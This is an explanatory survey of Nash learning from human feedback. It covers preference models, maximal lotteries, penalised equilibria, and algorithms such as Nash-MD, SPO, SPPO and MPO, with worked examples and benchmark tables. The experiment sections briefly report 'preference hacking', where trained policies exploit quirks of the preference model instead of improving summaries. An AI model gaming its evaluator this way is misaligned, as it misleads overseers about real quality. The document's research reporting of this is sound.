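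Their paper seems to be the first to propose this objective for training language models, but the objective had already appeared in the theory of RLHF. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), published a few months earlier, considers how to learn from comparisons between whole sequences of actions when no utility function explains the preferences. It adopts the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, as the goal. If a utility function does explain the preferences, and actions have predictable effects, the von Neumann winner is the ordinary optimal policy. Munos and colleagues added a training method suited to large networks and an experiment on text.

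### A model that compares two responses

A reward model reads one response and returns a score. A preference model reads two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and returns an estimate of $P(y \succ y')$. Munos and colleagues build theirs from a language model. They prompt it to judge which of two summaries is better, convert one of its output values into a number between 0 and 1, and train it on human comparisons by minimising

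$$-\log P_\theta(y^+ \succ y^-).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The loss resembles the one for a reward model, but the predicted share need not depend on a difference between two scores. A preference model can therefore represent the three-group cycle exactly, whereas the best-fitting rewards gave predictions that were off by 17 percentage points on every pair.

Munos and colleagues point out that preferences between policies can form a cycle even when preferences between responses do not. Suppose the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and everybody prefers higher numbers. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. No single score per policy can predict all three results. This cycle would not cause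 a problem for reward training, though, because a policy free to return any number would always return 9 under either reward training or Nash learning.

They also argue that maximising reward can conflict with people's preferences even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. For example, one policy might always return a response with score 2, while another returns a response with score 10 in 30% of cases and score 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average reward, at 3 against 2, but people prefer the first policy's response about 62% of the time. The conflict arises only if something keeps the policy from always returning the top-scoring response, such as a KL penalty or the limits of the network.

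Another argument is that the Bradley–Terry ranking can change with the distribution of sampled responses, because the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against that distribution. In the three-group population, three ways of sampling produce three different winners. The table gives each response's average win rate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie.

| Share of A, B, C among sampled responses | A | B | C | Highest reward |
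|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 51.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% | B |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 55.8% | 45.8% | 43.3% | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 55.5% | C |

The best possible preference model does not have this problem, because for every pair that can occur in the data, it predicts the true share of people who prefer the first response, however often the pair occurs. A real network will still be more accurate where it has seen more comparisons, so Munos and colleagues claim only that they expect a preference model to depend much less on the sampling. They see the main benefit in repeated training, where developers collect new comparisons from an updated policy. A reward model then needs relearning, while a preference model can build on what it has already learned.

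The paper's measurements don't test this claim directly. A preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of held-out comparisons, and a reward model of the same size agreed on about 76%. The gap is small, and the comparisons came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the result shows little about how the models would compare if the sampling distribution changed.

### The game between two policies

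For a single prompt, the preference for one policy over another is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first policy's response. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

One player picks $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, and the other picks $\pi'$ and receives the remainder, $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$.

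With finitely many responses, this is the game that defines maximal lotteries, on a different scale. The majority margin is $M(y,y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1$, so

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi^\top M \pi'.$$

Adding a constant to the payoffs and halving them doesn't change which strategies are best. The margin game has value zero, so $\pi^*$ solves the NLHF problem exactly when $\pi^{*\top} M \pi' \ge 0$ for every $\pi'$, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) states the same equivalence and describes the maximal lottery as the equilibrium of a self-play game as the penalty vanishes. Without a penalty, NLHF's target is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C in the three-group population, and the majority's answer every time in the 60–40 split.

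Munos and colleagues average the preference over a distribution of prompts. An opponent could copy the policy on every prompt except one and exploit a weakness there, so an unbeaten policy has to play a maximal lottery on each prompt. This assumes that the policy can answer each prompt independently, which a network with shared parameters can do only approximately.

The paper argues that the equilibrium respects diversity better than reward training, using an example of three groups who each care about only one comparison. The first group prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. If the first group makes up 30.4% of people and the other two 34.8% each, reward training always returns $y_1$. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third and the others shrink equally, reward training switches to always returning $y_2$. With the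 original group sizes, the equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 34.8% each and $y_3$ 30.4%, and these probabilities change only gradually as the groups grow or shrink.

Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of preferences and less sensitive to the exact mix of people. The example supports this for cyclic disagreement. But when people disagree over only two answers, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives the majority's answer, as reward maximisation does, and switches answers as soon as the majority does.

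### Adding a penalty

As in reward training, developers usually keep the policy near the reference policy, here written $\mu$, because the learned model may be unreliable elsewhere. Munos and colleagues add that the reference policy may be known to be safe. They charge both players for moving away from it:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu).$$

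The opponent's penalty counts in the first player's favour, which keeps the game symmetric. The two players' payoffs also still add up to one.

This regularised game always has exactly one equilibrium. The preference term is linear in each player's policy, and the KL term makes the first player's payoff strictly concave in $\pi$, so each opposing policy has only one best reply. Without the KL term, the game can have several equilibria when responses tie.

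To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent $\pi'$ fixed. The first player then maximises the average of $P(y \succ \pi')$, the win rate of each response against the opponent, minus a KL penalty. Reward training solves the same problem with a reward in place of the win rate, so the same exponential formula gives the best reply. At equilibrium the opponent plays the same policy, and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\tau}\right).$$

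The policy appears on both sides because the value of a response depends on what the policy tends to return. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* calls this solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often but not always.

In the 60–40 split this equation has a simple solution. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority's answer. That answer wins against the policy with probability $0.5p + 0.6(1-p)$, and the minority's answer wins with probability $0.4p + 0.5(1-p)$. The difference is 0.1 whatever $p$ is. With a uniform reference policy, the odds of the majority's answer are therefore

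$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{0.1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ the odds are $e$, so the policy gives the majority's answer about 73% of the time. The table shows how this probability and the three-group equilibrium change with the penalty, again with a uniform reference policy.

| $\tau$ | Majority's answer, 60–40 split | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 31.7% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 43.9% | 32.2% | 23.8% |
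| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 50.6% | 21.2% | 28.3% |
| no penalty | 100% | 50% | 20% | 30% |

A reader cannot infer the size of the majority or the strength of the penalty from the 73% alone. A penalty weight of about 0.247 would make the policy give the majority's answer exactly 60% of the time, but the same weight would turn an 80–20 split into 77% and a 90–10 split into 84%. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference favours the minority's answer by 80 to 20, the trained policy gives the majority's answer only 40% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$.

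The same $\tau$ also has different effects in the two methods. At $\tau = 0.1$, reward training turned the 60–40 split into 98% because its rewards are on a logarithmic scale, where that split is a gap of 0.41. The corresponding gap in win rates is only 0.1.

B is slightly ahead of A in the top row of the table, as it is under Borda. A heavy penalty keeps the policy close to uniform, and a response's win rate against a uniform policy is its Borda score. As the penalty weakens, the opponent moves towards the maximal lottery, and B drops from first place to last.

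### Voting properties under the penalty

The theorems about maximal lotteries don't automatically apply to a policy trained with a regularisation penalty. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 conference paper on this question, Ezgi Korkmaz's *The axiomatic value of regularization in AI alignment from human preferences*. An abstract that appears to describe the same work under another title, *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, reports a proof that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. Borda still fails key axioms when regularised. The abstract presents this as a reason to prefer game-based methods to standard reward training when both are regularised, as they are in practice.

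The fixed-point condition is enough to check several properties, including population consistency, which still holds if the groups share a reference policy and a penalty weight. Suppose two groups of annotators separately produce the same equilibrium $\pi^*$. In each group, the win rate of every response $y$ against $\pi^*$ then equals $\tau \log(\pi^*(y)/\mu(y))$ plus a constant. Pooling the groups averages their win rates, so the condition still holds and $\pi^*$ is also the equilibrium for the pooled group.

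With the penalty, the method is no longer Condorcet consistent, because the majority's answer in the 60–40 split no longer gets 100%. The Condorcet winner may not even be the most likely response. Suppose 51% of people rank A first, the other 49% rank it last, and 90% of all people prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, B gets 50% and A about 44%. The penalty keeps some probability on C, which helps B more than A because more people prefer B to C than prefer A to C.

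Independence of clones, which maximal lotteries satisfy exactly, now holds only in part and depends on the reference policy. Suppose the minority's answer in the 60–40 split comes in two versions that people like equally. If the reference policy gives all three texts the same probability, the majority's answer falls from 73% to 58% at $\tau = 0.1$. If the two versions instead split the probability of one half that the minority's answer had before, the majority's answer stays at 73%. Splitting is the more natural assumption for a language model, because its probabilities over all possible texts add up to one whether or not anyone lists the paraphrases. Even then, the two versions together lose a little of their share if people prefer one to the other.

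The penalty makes the outcome clearly more stable. When support for one of two answers moves from 49.9% to 50.1%, the maximal lottery jumps from never returning that answer to always returning it. With $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the answer's probability rises only from 49.75% to 50.25%. Ma and colleagues show that in games with a strongly convex penalty, the equilibrium moves by at most the change in the payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty. This stability would reduce the near-duplicate problem, in which a slightly better paraphrase can take all the probability in a close contest. The drawback is that a bare majority no longer gets its way completely, though some people will regard that as an improvement.

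### Nash-MD

A policy trained only against its latest version can cycle without reaching the equilibrium if the population's preferences are cyclic. When the policy mostly returns A, the best reply is C; the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. In older methods such as fictitious play, which trains against the average of all past policies, that average approaches the equilibrium even if the latest policy keeps changing. For a large language model, this would mean storing many past copies and sampling from them.

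Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method that limits how far a distribution moves at each step. Writing $\eta$ for the step size, each round works as follows:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities and rescaling:
$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$
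2. Find the win rate of each response against this mixture, $P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mu})$.
3. Starting from the mixture, raise the probability of responses with high win rates:
$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t^{\mu})\big).$$

Suppose the split is 60–40, the reference policy is uniform, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$. In each update, mixing shrinks the log-odds of the majority's answer by a tenth, and the difference in win rates then adds 0.1. Starting from even odds, the answer's probability rises to 52.5%, 54.7% and 56.7% over the first three updates and eventually settles at 73.1%.

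Ordinary mirror descent would use the same mixture as its starting point but would measure win rates against the current policy. Nash-MD measures them against the mixture. With this change, Munos and colleagues can prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_t) + 2\eta^2,$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the regularised equilibrium. Each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance and may add an error of up to $2\eta^2$. Large steps make faster progress but leave a larger final error. For a run of $T$ rounds with $\eta = \log T/(\tau T)$, the bound becomes

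$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau \,\|\, \pi_0) + \frac{2\log T}{\tau^2}\right)\frac{1}{T}.$$

The distance shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee covers the latest policy, not just an average of past ones, so developers can discard the earlier policies. This property is called last-iterate convergence.

The bound is weak when the penalty is small, because $\tau^2$ is in the denominator. With $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 rounds, roughly the settings of the experiment below, the second term alone allows a divergence of about 29, and two distributions with a divergence that large could have almost nothing in common. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each response separately and knows every win rate exactly.

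For a language model, Munos and colleagues therefore use an approximation, Nash-MD-PG (PG for policy gradient). They draw a prompt and sample one response from the current policy and another from the mixture. The preference model then estimates the probability that the first response is preferred to the second. If this is above one half, the update makes the first response more likely, and otherwise less likely, with a correction for the KL penalty. Human judges could replace the preference model if they were available to compare responses as the policy produced them.

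Sampling whole responses from the mixture is impractical, so the researchers mix the two models' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This only approximates the mixture in the theorem, and they leave the difference for later work. They also replace the weight on the reference policy, $\eta\tau$ in the theorem, with a separate setting $\beta$. The policy plays against itself at $\beta = 0$ and against only the fixed reference policy at $\beta = 1$. Researchers have since proposed other algorithms for finding the same equilibrium.

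### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, using a public dataset of human comparisons with 92,820 training examples. The preference and reward models were both T5X-XL networks with 3 billion parameters. The policies were smaller T5X-L networks, first trained on example summaries. This starting model was also the reference policy. All further training ran for 10,000 steps, with $\tau = 0.008$ for the game-based methods and $\tau = 0.05$ for the reward-trained baseline. They chose each value of $\tau$ from several candidates.

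The judge was another language model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, which compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The margin of error was at most 2.3 percentage points. The table shows how often each policy's summary beat the reward-trained policy's, according to both this judge and the regularised preference used in training.

| Opponent during training | Training preference | PaLM 2 Large |
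|---|---|---|
| itself ($\beta = 0$) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| mixture, $\beta = 0.125$ | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| mixture, $\beta = 0.25$ | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| mixture, $\beta = 0.375$ | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| mixture, $\beta = 0.5$ | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| mixture, $\beta = 0.625$ | 45.0% | 43.6% |
| mixture, $\beta = 0.75$ | 34.0% | 28.4% |
| reference policy ($\beta = 1$) | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of its comparisons with the reward-trained policy, which itself beat the starting model 99% of the time. The same version also came out ahead under the training preference, so its selection doesn't depend on the judge that produced the 59.8% figure.

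The other results are less clear. Munos and colleagues describe the versions with $\beta$ at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 as outperforming all other models, but the 51.9% for $\beta = 0.25$ is within the margin of error of a tie. It is also lower than the results on either side, 59.8% and 56.1%, for no obvious reason, though variation between training runs could be responsible. Most of the advantage under the training preference disappears under the independent judge. Self-play, for example, falls from 74.1% to 48.9%. Some of what these policies learned probably suited the preference model more than it improved the summaries.

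The policy trained only against the reference policy beat it 94% of the time but lost to nearly everything else. The researchers suggest this may be "preference hacking", or exploiting quirks of the preference model. They also tried Nash-EMA, which trains a policy against a model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters. The four versions of Nash-EMA won between 32% and 51% of their comparisons with the reward-trained policy.

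"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" calls its experiment a proof of concept. It used small models and a judge model from 2023, no human rated the final summaries, and people may not disagree very deeply on the task. The results suggest that training against a mixed opponent can raise average win rates. They don't show whether the policies learned to mix answers when people were divided, because the experiment measured neither cycles in the preferences nor the spread of the responses. At $\tau = 0.008$, if two answers started out equally likely and people preferred one of them 60 to 40, the trained policy would give the majority's answer well over 99.9% of the time.

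### Averages that hide bad outcomes

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* criticises NLHF's objective for considering only the expected win rate. A response that some people strongly favour and others strongly reject can score the same as one that everybody finds acceptable, and a policy that usually wins but occasionally does serious harm can score the same as one that never does. The paper replaces the expectation with a convex risk measure, a tool from financial mathematics that can give extra weight to bad outcomes.

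Developers can apply such a measure to different sources of variation, including groups of annotators and the opponent's responses. The main analysis applies it to the opponent's responses, so a response loses value if it does badly against some of the policy's other likely responses, even if it does well on average. The paper proves that the modified game still has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, so training needs only one model. It also reports safety improvements in its experiments, with no statistically significant drop in the preference win rate.

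Protecting a minority of people in this way would require applying the measure to groups of annotators. The training data would also have to record which group each judgement came from, information that the population preference does not include.

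## Algorithms that train language models by self-play

The convergence proof for Nash-MD does not cover language models, which can produce an unlimited number of texts and whose parameters affect all of them at once. In practice, an algorithm samples a few responses per prompt, estimates how often each would beat the others, and adjusts the network slightly to make the winners more likely. Since 2024 researchers have proposed many versions of this procedure, which differ in the choice of opponent, in how the win rate enters the update, and in whether the guarantee applies to the final policy or only to an average over training.

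### Why one policy is enough

The standard way to solve a two-player game by learning is to train two policies against each other, but this requires memory for two networks and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy playing against itself works equally well. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), is designed to find the minimax winner, also called the maximal lottery.

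The proof relies on the symmetry of the margins. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, each faces the same opponent and receives the same payoffs, so both make the same change. Their policies therefore stay identical in every round, which makes the second player redundant.

The learning rule must have *no regret*: over a long run, its average payoff must come arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Write $p_t$ for the policy in round $t$, $M$ for the matrix of majority margins, and $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ for the total shortfall after $T$ rounds. For every fixed policy $q$,

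$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q^\top M p_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^\top M p_t \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

The second sum is zero, because a policy always ties with itself. The first sum equals the margin of $q$ over the average policy $\bar p = (p_1 + \dots + p_T)/T$. So no policy can beat $\bar p$ by more than $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. This bound shrinks towards zero, so $\bar p$ approaches a maximal lottery. With a common learning rule, the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Swamy and colleagues show that it falls faster, roughly as $1/T$, if one policy beats all others by a clear margin.

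For a language model, one such rule is

$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,(M p_t)(y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $(M p_t)(y)$ is the expected margin of response $y$ over a response from the current policy. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward. To estimate the reward, one samples several responses to a prompt, asks a preference model or a person to compare them in pairs, and gives each response its share of wins. The reward changes as the policy changes. In the three-group population, A wins 65% of comparisons when the policy always returns B, but only 40% when it always returns C. A reward model has to give A the same score in both situations. The price of the changing reward is that each prompt needs at least two responses, where a reward model can score one alone.

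Swamy and colleagues motivate SPO with a population split evenly between two options. A reward model trained on finite data will score one option slightly higher by accident, and the trained policy will then almost always return that option, leaving half the people dissatisfied. SPO does not remove this problem. In an exact tie, every mixture of the two options is a maximal lottery, including always returning the same one. If the preference model errs slightly in favour of one option, always returning that option is the only equilibrium. The argument is sound for preference cycles, where the equilibrium must mix options.

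### The control experiments

The experiments on SPO used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. The baseline was a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons throughout training, which makes it stronger than the usual reward model trained once. Both methods used the same policy networks and reinforcement-learning algorithms.

In the test closest to voting, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups and calculated the exact maximal lottery for each mixture. SPO came very close to that lottery every time, while the policy trained on the reward model typically ended up returning a single option.

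A second test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. Each final position lost to positions a little further round the circle, so no direction was best. Within any direction, positions further from the centre were preferred. The maximal lottery should spread evenly over all directions. During training the robot traced full circles with a radius of about 10. Its positions were evenly spread only over the course of training, as the guarantee for the average policy suggests.

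The other tests had no cycles:

- When a known reward determined the preferences, SPO learned as fast as the reward model or faster, although this setting should favour a reward model.
- When the researchers flipped some of the comparisons at random, SPO kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out such noise, and SPO as implemented had no learned model to do so.
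- In the last task the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the total for the final quarter of each run below a limit. SPO consistently found policies that did this, and the reward model often failed.

The results support SPO where preferences are cyclic or depend on a whole sequence of actions. They also show a weakness when judgements are noisy, as human annotators' are. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might correct this weakness, and the later work on language models uses one. They also point out that ordinary reward training may approach the same average if developers refit the reward model often enough to comparisons of the policy's latest responses. SPO's advantage is therefore clearer over a reward model that developers fit once than over one they keep updating. A later experiment applied SPO to a language model with cyclic preferences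 over three colours.

### SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization and iterative Nash policy optimisation

Yue Wu and co-workers proposed a similarly named method in 2024, independently of SPO. It is also called Self-Play Preference Optimization, but its abbreviation is SPPO. It targets the same unpenalised game but replaces reinforcement learning with regression. Taking logarithms in the update rule above shows that the change in a response's log-probability should equal its win rate times a constant, minus a normalising term. SPPO approximates the normalising term by assuming an average win rate of one half, and trains the new policy $\pi$ to minimise

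$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round, $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate against it, and $\beta$ controls the step size. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons should become $e$ times as likely, and one that wins 40% should become less likely by the same factor. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each round samples five responses per prompt and PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates their win rates. Training takes three rounds, each with a different third of about 60,000 prompts.

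Direct Nash Optimization, which Corby Rosset and co-workers at Microsoft published in the same year, turns the win rates into pairs of better and worse responses. It keeps the pairs with a large difference and trains on them with a contrastive loss like that of DPO. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's answers with its own. The result was strong for a model of that size in 2024, but GPT-4 Turbo had also supplied the training preferences, so the same model guided the training and judged the result.

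Iterative Nash policy optimisation, by Yuheng Zhang and co-workers, needs fewer judgements because its loss uses the outcomes of single comparisons instead of an estimated win rate for each response. It also keeps a penalty for leaving the original reference policy, so its target is the regularised equilibrium, as in Nash-MD. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, compare the methods' guarantees. Those for SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization cover only the average policy over all rounds. The guarantee for Iterative Nash policy optimisation covers the final policy, but only in the regularised game.

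### Cycling around the equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the difference matters. Each option beats one other with certainty, and the only maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. If the policy starts at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and follows the SPO rule with $\eta = 1$, paper gains probability first because rock is common. Scissors gains once paper is common, and then rock gains again. The middle columns of the table show the policy at each turn.

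| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock, with look-ahead | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 61% | 18% | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| 9 | 14% | 10% | 76% | 39% | 30% | 31% |
| 14 | 87% | 7% | 7% | 31% | 34% | 35% |

Under the plain rule, the policy moves further from the equilibrium with every round. The product of the three probabilities is largest at the equilibrium, where they are equal. The three margins add up to zero, so multiplying the probabilities by the margins' exponentials leaves the product unchanged. The rule then divides each probability by the sum of the new weights, which is greater than one unless all the margins are zero, so the product falls. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it.

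The average of the fourteen policies from round 0 to round 13 is much more balanced, at 33% rock, 29% paper and 38% scissors, whereas the policy in round 14 returns rock 87% of the time. SPO guarantees only that the average approaches the equilibrium (*average-iterate convergence*), whereas with Nash-MD the latest policy itself converges (*last-iterate convergence*). If a developer using SPO deploys only the latest policy, to avoid storing the earlier ones, users get whichever answer the cycle had reached when training stopped.

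This problem arises only with cyclic preferences. In the 60–40 split, the same rule moves steadily towards the majority's answer and stays there. Cycles are also the cases in which the equilibrium has to be a lottery over more than one answer, so an algorithm without last-iterate convergence is unreliable in the cases where the lottery would matter.

### Moving the reference and looking ahead

A KL penalty stops the cycling by pulling each new policy towards a fixed reference, but it also changes the equilibrium. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), a method by Wang and colleagues, keeps the penalty but updates the reference. It trains towards the regularised equilibrium, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. Within each stage, the distance to the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, whereas the plain rule's average improves only as $1/\sqrt{T}$.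 Each stage's regularised equilibrium is closer to the maximal lottery than the previous one, and the sequence converges to it.

For example, when $\tau = 0.1$ and the reference is uniform, the first stage for the three-group population ends at the regularised equilibrium from the previous section.

| Stage | A | B | C | KL divergence from the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 0.038 |
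| 2 | 53% | 26% | 22% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 0.012 |
| 4 | 56% | 17% | 27% | 0.008 |
| limit | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0 |

The policy still circles, but inwards. A fixed reference would leave it at the first row.

Wang and colleagues argue that reaching the original equilibrium is an improvement because the regularised one fails to reflect people's true preferences. Whether it is an improvement depends on the kind of disagreement. In the 60–40 split, the probability of the majority's answer is 73% after the first stage, 88% after the second and 95% after the third, and it approaches 100% with further stages. Only the penalty kept the minority's answer in use, and MPO gradually removes the penalty's influence.

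The implementation simplifies the theory by replacing the reference after a set number of steps, because it cannot detect when a stage has reached its equilibrium. It replaces the opponent at the same time, so only one extra model has to be in memory.

Other methods prevent cycling by looking ahead. An *extragradient* step makes a trial update, measures the win rates against the trial policy, and then uses those win rates to make the real update from the original starting point. The right-hand columns of the rock-paper-scissors table use this rule with the same step size. After fourteen rounds the policy is within three percentage points of equal thirds. The win rates against the trial policy reflect the coming rise in paper, so the real update corrects for it in advance.

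In 2025, Runlong Zhou and co-workers applied this look-ahead idea to language models as Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). The same year, Daniil Tiapkin and co-workers applied mirror-prox methods to Nash learning. These methods use the same look-ahead, with updates that multiply probabilities. In both cases, the last policy's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step. In Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, also from 2025, the policy competes against a population of policies, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting one opponent's weakness.

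According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, looking ahead requires one more round of preference judgements per update, but it corrects cycling and tolerates games with weaker regularisation. The paper's experiments on safety training show no clear practical benefit. They measured how often a policy's response was both preferred by a judge model and safer than the opponent's, on the eighth of prompts where the policy did worst. On randomly chosen prompts, the version with look-ahead (extragradient) steps scored 27.9%, a version without them 27.1%, and one based on Nash mirror descent 22.9%, with uncertainties of 8 to 12 points. On prompts with the most severe safety violations, the version without look-ahead scored slightly higher. The EGPO model released by its developers scored only 4.8% on the random prompts, but the method did better when retrained in the paper's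 own set-up, which suggests that details of the training set-up can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Benchmark results

In Wang and colleagues' safety experiment, MPO trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, for three rounds. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after the first round and 79.5% after the third, when it lost 9.6% and tied the rest. A version trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30.1% and tied 54.2%. The researchers conclude that a policy trained without self-play overfits to its opponent, much as reward training can overfit to a reward model.

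MPO also worked better when the reference policy moved than when it stayed fixed. This agrees with the theory but has a simpler explanation. A moving reference lets the policy get further from its starting point, and further training towards safe answers may have been enough to improve the test results. On Llama-3-8B, four rounds of MPO raised the average score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests only from 33.2 to 34.0.

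Some of the most recent figures come from Chen and colleagues, who examined why SPPO can get worse with more training. They found that PairRM often gives one response a decisive win even when the two responses mean nearly the same thing, and SPPO then trains the policy to reproduce this noise. Their version, S-SPPO, measures the similarity $S$ of two responses with a separate model and shrinks the target accordingly:

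$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big).$$

It also pushes the network's internal representations of the better and worse responses apart. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for AlpacaEval 2.0, and the length-controlled figure corrects for its bias toward long answers. In MT-Bench, a judge model grades conversations. Arena-Hard reports win rates on difficult open-ended requests.

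| Method and round | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, round 1 | 35.7% | 36.3% | 8.01 | 31.0 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 44.8% | 46.8% | 7.93 | 29.8 |
| S-SPPO, round 1 | 38.2% | 40.4% | 8.03 | 30.0 |
| S-SPPO, round 3 | 47.5% | 52.2% | 8.22 | 31.5 |

Before this training the model scored 28.3% in the length-controlled comparison, so both methods helped substantially by this measure. The deterioration that S-SPPO is meant to fix is modest. Plain SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell by 1.2 points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a severe collapse, and its score on AlpacaEval rose in every round.

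The choice of preference model also affects the outcome. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained policies with SPPO and its own variant of SPPO, using a preference model that can represent cyclic preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, these policies had higher raw win rates than those trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

These experiments used research versions of language models with two to eight billion parameters. The papers report benchmark scores and do not describe any use of self-play training in a public product.

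### Why these scores say little about disagreement

A benchmark such as AlpacaEval compares every policy with the same fixed opponent. A policy's win rate is then an average of the win rates of its responses, so always returning the best single response scores at least as well as any mixture. If the opponent always returns B to the three-group population, a policy that always returns A wins 65% of the comparisons, while the maximal lottery wins 50%, as it does against every response in the cycle. The benchmark would rank the policy that always returns A first, although a policy that always returns C would beat it by 60 to 40.

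Using a single judge model is another limitation. The judge has one set of tastes, so a high score shows that the policy satisfies the judge, but not whether different groups of people each find their preferred answer among the responses. On the leaderboard that Chen and colleagues reproduce, their 8-billion-parameter model scores 41.0%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5% and an early GPT-4 at 35.3%. This ranking is better evidence that the measure is narrow than that their model is the best of the three.

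Some changes that improve scores could also make a model worse at representing disagreement. S-SPPO treats similar texts as nearly equivalent. If two responses have a similarity of 0.8 and 60% of people prefer one of them, the training target for that preference is 52%. This is sensible for paraphrases, but two answers may differ by a single word, such as "legal" in place of "illegal", and people may care a great deal about the difference. Chen and colleagues prove that the average policy still approaches an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for the adjusted preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* reports that response quality varied three to five times less for its risk-adjusted policies than for the starting model, and presents this as an advantage. It may well be an advantage for safety, but a benchmark that favours consistent output is a poor test of a method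 whose purpose is to vary answers when people disagree.

A direct test would collect rankings from people in known groups, calculate the target lottery, and compare it with how often each response appears in a large sample. The cyclic three-option test in the SPO paper did this on a small scale, without text.

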